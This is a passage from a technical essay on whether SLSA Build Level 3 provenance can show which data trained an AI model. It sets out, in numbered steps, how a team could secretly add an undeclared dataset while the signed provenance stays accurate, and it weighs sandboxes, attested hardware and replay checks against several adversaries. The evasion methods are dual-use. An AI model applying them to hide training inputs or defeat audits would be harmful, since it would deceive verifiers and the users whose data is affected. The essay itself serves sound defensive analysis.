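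Under SLSA, whether the team's statement is a forgery depends on how *D′* got into the training run, though this would matter little to a customer whose messages ended up in the model. If an engineer added *D′* through a remote login that the platform failed to record, the statement is a forgery. If a library in the declared image downloaded it, the statement is true, because a run with those parameters did produce *W*.

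Code review can help here, but reviewing *C* isn't enough. Many training programs can continue from a checkpoint and stop after a chosen number of steps. If someone starts *C* from a finished model and sets the number of steps to zero, a fully reviewed program will copy its input to its output. The provenance will list the right commit, and only the parameters will show that *C* did no training. SLSA advises verifiers to reject any parameters they don't recognise.

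A verifier can conclude that *C* produced *W* from *D* if nothing else could have. For that to be true, someone must have reviewed everything that runs on the nodes, including the libraries in the container image. The parameters must identify the data and any starting checkpoint by digest rather than by name, because datasets often change without getting a new version number, as Google's 2024 white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, points out. The nodes must also be unable to read anything that the parameters don't list.

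Level 3 doesn't impose this last restriction. SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that required "hermetic" builds, which can't use undeclared inputs, and a complete list of dependencies. SLSA is considering these requirements for a future Level 4 but hasn't committed to them.

Google's white paper describes three ways to record what a training job reads:

- The libraries that load data and save checkpoints can keep a log. Training code with root could bypass them, though, and Google says it is hard to cover every way of reading a dataset.
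- The company can search the logs of its storage systems, which training code can't edit if they are kept off the nodes. It is often hard to match these low-level entries to particular models, and a download from an outside server wouldn't appear in them.
- A sandbox can block every input that isn't on a declared list and record the rest. Google considers this the ideal, but a company would have to make all its teams use it.

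Of the three, only the sandbox would stop the team's library from fetching *D′*.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and bans customer code altogether. Users submit a model, a dataset and settings, and a fixed, vetted workflow trains the model. The training machine also signs the record, much as in GitHub's single-job design. This is defensible only because the machine runs no customer code, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say that allowing arbitrary code there would undermine the platform's guarantees.

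This approach is less flexible. The prototype supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, and someone must vet any new training script before the platform can run it. That vetting would be difficult for a laboratory that changes its training code every day. Such a platform must also reject uploaded models that contain code. According to Google's white paper, Python's pickle format and some TensorFlow models can run arbitrary code when a program loads them.

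Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that protected hardware could later make it safe to run more kinds of user code. That would require a further barrier inside the protected machine, between the signer and the training code.

A tester with an ordinary tenant's rights could check whether a particular platform has closed the gap. The tester would put a marked dataset on an outside server and on the cluster's shared storage, train a starting checkpoint on it, and submit runs that try to use each of the three. Every run should either fail or produce provenance that lists the undeclared input.

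### Training outside the platform's boundary

Level 3 isolates the build environment, so its value for a model depends on whether the accelerator nodes belong to that environment. They may not, because SLSA allows a build to call a remote execution service or a self-hosted runner outside the platform's trust boundary. SLSA explains that Level 3 only ensures "that a well-intentioned build runs securely", and here the build itself makes the outside call.

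The team could use this exception to hide *D′*:

1. The team adds a short launch script to good/my-model, next to the reviewed training code. A hosted platform that meets Level 3 runs the script in a fresh virtual machine.
2. The script sends *C* to the company's own training cluster. The team has root on every node there, and nobody keeps reliable records.
3. Someone on the team adds *D′* to the data directory. Several weeks later, the cluster saves *W*.
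4. A second short job on the hosted platform downloads *W* and reports its hash as the output. The platform's control plane signs the provenance.

Every field in this provenance is accurate. Both short jobs ran in isolation, and neither could reach the signing key. The commit contains a configuration file that names *D*, so a reader would naturally assume the team trained on *D* alone.

SLSA's rule for self-hosted runners doesn't catch this either, because the cluster supplied only a file and no other information for the provenance.

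An automated verifier would probably accept the result. SLSA's sample verifier configuration credits Level 3 to slsa-github-generator's generic generator, which signs whatever hashes the calling workflow gives it. Anyone who copied that entry would credit Level 3 to weights from any cluster, as long as the repository and workflow matched the expected ones.

To notice the problem, a verifier would have to find out where the training ran. Anyone with access to the repository can see that the launch script submits a job elsewhere, but users of a closed model can't. They may still be able to check how long the build took, because provenance can include its start and finish times. A job that lasted 20 minutes can't have trained a model that takes 512 GPUs several weeks. A launch script that waits for the cluster to finish would pass this check, and the verifier would then need to know that the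 platform's machines have no GPUs. The platform's operator could look for more direct evidence, such as a credential for the training cluster among the job's secrets.

An assessor who followed SLSA's guidance might still miss the forged claim. SLSA's questions for assessors include whether build environments can call out to remote execution, but the follow-up question is about how the operator stops them from tampering with the control plane or other builds. An operator could answer that well even if all the training ran on an unprotected cluster.

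The exception affects the three designs differently. An outside signer such as Tekton Chains would have to read the training scheduler's records. With attested hardware, a launch script in a confidential virtual machine would get a genuine report about a machine that did no training, so the verifier needs reports that cover all 64 training nodes. A signer that rechecks steps depends much less on where the training happened, because replaying enough steps with *D* alone will expose *D′* if the results don't match.

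An assessment could settle the matter for a given platform by stating whether the build environment includes the accelerator nodes, but it may not be public. Under SLSA, operators who assess themselves should publish their evidence, but evidence submitted to a third-party auditor can remain private. In that case, the auditor's certificate should at least identify the machines it covers.

### Who is trying to forge the statement

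The three positions disagree partly about whom to defend against. *D′* could come from a compromised dependency, a rogue researcher, a cluster administrator or the laboratory itself.

A compromised library dependency runs as root on every node as part of the declared code. An outside signer keeps the library from changing the commit or the image digest in the provenance, but not from adding *D′* to the training. An attested environment also protects the record of which library ran against tampering by a dishonest operator, provided that the training code can't reach the signer. Rechecking exposes the library only if the library can't get *D′* during the replay. If *D′* is small enough to fit inside the library's package, the library could get past all three defenses.

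A rogue researcher wants to add *D′* to one particular run. Google built the internal system that became SLSA against insiders like this, so that no single employee could change production code without approval. An outside signer is enough if the researcher can't log in to the nodes, edit the job records or use an input that the provenance omits. An attested environment can also show outsiders that the machines had no login service. If the researcher still gets in, replaying 1% of steps will almost certainly reveal *D′* if it affected thousands of them, but will miss it about 95% of the time if it affected only five.

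An outside signer offers no technical protection against the cluster's administrators, and attested hardware keeps out only those who can't open the servers. Rechecking helps if the administrator doesn't control the checker. SLSA notes a similar limit on rebuilding software to confirm its provenance, since one vulnerability could let an attacker compromise every rebuilder if they all run the same pipeline software. A replay service run by the training cluster's administrators would have the same weakness.

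The laboratory is the hardest adversary because it may control the code, the cluster and the signer. SLSA doesn't cover organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and it offers no solution for them when the source code is closed. A separate signer that belongs to the laboratory will sign whatever the laboratory enters in its records. Attested hardware helps only if someone independent of the laboratory controls physical access to it.

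Outsiders could recheck the training themselves, and Choi and colleagues show what they would need. The laboratory gives them a transcript containing the training data, the code, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. The outsiders can replay only a few of the intervals, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test for the rest. It relies on their finding that a model fits examples unusually well just after training on them. They measure this for an example *d* and saved weights *W*ᵢ as

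*M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) = average loss on unseen data − loss on *d*,

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the laboratory really used *d* in a given interval, *M* should usually jump between the weights saved before it and those saved after it. By checking a sample of examples, the verifier can estimate an upper limit on the share of the declared data that the laboratory skipped. Choi and colleagues found the pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, and say that their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing cost of training.

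The jump test is of limited use against the team's lie, because the team used *D′* in addition to *D*, so the declared examples would still show their jumps. To expose *D′*, the verifier would have to replay an interval that used it, and Choi and colleagues accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a few extra examples. They also describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of security and assume that the laboratory will trust the verifier with its data and weights.

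For now, outsiders mostly have to take laboratories at their word. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that a developer could present a false or partial training set without anyone detecting it, and that even honest developers have reasons to under-report unplanned changes made to get a model working. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that rules based on the total computing used in training also depend on companies' own reports.

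Different evidence would settle the question for each adversary. For a compromised dependency, a company could give testers root on every node of a real training cluster and several weeks to try to make its signer sign a false statement. For researchers and administrators, it could publish an assessment of who can change the job records, who approves those changes, and whether the same people control the checker. For a laboratory, the best evidence would be a blind trial in which the laboratory secretly added *D′* to some runs and outside auditors, with only their normal access, tried to identify those runs.

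### Published Level 3 claims for training

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly claimed SLSA Build Level 3 for large-scale training. A company could meet the requirements without announcing it, but outsiders would have no evidence to examine.

Even basic provenance for training still seems uncommon. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos say in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about a model's data, code and build environment to the model itself. At an industry meeting in September 2025, participants discussed attestations for individual training steps as a new idea, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026).

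Some existing signatures could be mistaken for Level 3 provenance. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue at publication since March 2025. These signatures let users confirm that they have the file NVIDIA released, but don't show how the model was trained. CoSAI points out that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible as well as at publication. The third of CoSAI's own three maturity levels for model signing calls for detailed signed records of how a developer made the model, but doesn't set the same rules as SLSA Level 3 for isolating the signing key.

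Google came closest to a public statement on the subject in its 2024 white paper, which said it was adopting SLSA's format to sign provenance for its models. The provenance ties each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider can't replace the weights unnoticed. But Google called SLSA's higher build levels "particularly challenging" for models, because training is long, expensive and hard to sandbox.

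The white paper also describes a common practice that conflicts with Level 3. Because restarting a long run is expensive, many training libraries let people "sideload" new data or code into a job that is already running. The team could add *D′* this way without changing the reviewed code. To claim Level 3, a platform would have to disable such features or list everything people sent through them as external parameters.
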